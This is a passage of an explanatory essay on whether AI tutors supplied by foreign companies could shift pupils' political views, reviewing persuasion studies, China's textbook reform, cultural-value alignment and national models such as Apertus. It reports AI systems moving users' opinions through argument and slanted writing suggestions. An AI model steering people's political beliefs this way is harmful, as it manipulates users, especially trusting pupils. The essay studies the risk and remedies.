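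People are harder to persuade on subjects they already have firm views about. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked likely Trump voters to talk to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris. The voters moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points.

Some effects last longer. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had Americans who believed in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. But the effect may have lasted because the AI was arguing for something true and had good evidence.

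The models in these experiments were all instructed to persuade adults. An AI tutor helping with algebra has no such instructions, and most of what pupils ask has nothing to do with politics. But pupils may use a tutor for ten years, know less about politics than adults do, and trust the tutor because their school chose it. Nobody seems to have followed pupils for years to see whether an AI tutor changed their political views, so the effects measured in adults could overstate or understate the effect on pupils.

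In an experiment closer to schoolwork, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards showed that their opinions had moved the same way. Pupils who write history essays with a slanted assistant could be influenced without ever arguing about politics with it.

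The best evidence that schooling can change political beliefs comes from China, which introduced new politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, so pupils of nearly the same age studied from different books. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, were more likely to consider China democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These differences remained years after some of the students had started high school.

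That study makes a lasting effect on pupils quite plausible. But the Chinese government had also written the exams, trained the teachers and controlled what newspapers could print. A foreign company that supplies one app would be competing with teachers, parents and everything else pupils see online, so it would find it much harder to influence pupils than the government that runs their schools would.

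### Making the tutors local

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions given to a foreign model. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the values expressed in GPT models' answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories. By default, those values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, it stayed the same or got worse. Even with such instructions, the supplier could change the underlying model at any time.

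GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that Estonia's language institute is helping to improve how foreign AI models handle Estonian, which only about a million people speak. The government could also write a few hundred questions about Estonian history and politics and run them again whenever the supplier updates its model. That would catch large changes quite cheaply, though it might miss a small slant spread over many answers.

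The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre trained a model, Apertus, from scratch and released it in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its parameters, so anyone can check what it learned from. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and about 40% of it was not in English.

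The largest version of Apertus did about as well on general tests as models Meta released in 2024, so it was well behind the frontier from the start. That may be good enough for many school subjects, since pupils in Nigeria seem to have benefited from an even older model. Apertus also shows what resources a country needs to build its own model. Switzerland had a supercomputer with thousands of Nvidia chips and two of the best technical universities in Europe, while El Salvador has neither.

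Adapting an open model, as Uganda did with Sunflower, is more realistic for most countries. Singapore's national AI programme has built versions of its model for Southeast Asian languages on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Retraining can also undo political restrictions that the developer knows about. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

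A government that writes the instructions for its country's tutors can keep out foreign propaganda, but it can also insert its own. In a country without a free press, a foreign tutor might give pupils more truthful answers than a local one.

### Would a threat to switch off the tutors work?

Governments can tolerate a lot of lost schooling before it forces them to change policy. UNESCO estimated that by January 2021, COVID-19 had fully closed schools for an average of 14 weeks worldwide. Pupils lost a great deal, and some will earn less all their lives as a result, but the economic cost comes too late to give a foreign government much leverage in a dispute. A country that lost its AI tutors would suffer much less harm, because its schools would stay open and it could move pupils to an open model within weeks or months.

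The evidence suggests that supplying another country's tutors would give some influence over its education, because models carry political assumptions, conversations with them can change people's opinions, and suppliers can alter the models without asking schools. It doesn't show that this influence would amount to control. It is unknown how much a tutor would influence pupils, and even less certain whether any of that influence would benefit the supplier's government.

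The supplier would have more leverage if a country came to rely on AI tutors so heavily that it stopped training teachers. After 20 years, the country might have classrooms that nobody could run without the software. Even then, any AI tutor that worked would do, and several countries might be able to provide one. The country could also avoid the problem by continuing to train teachers.
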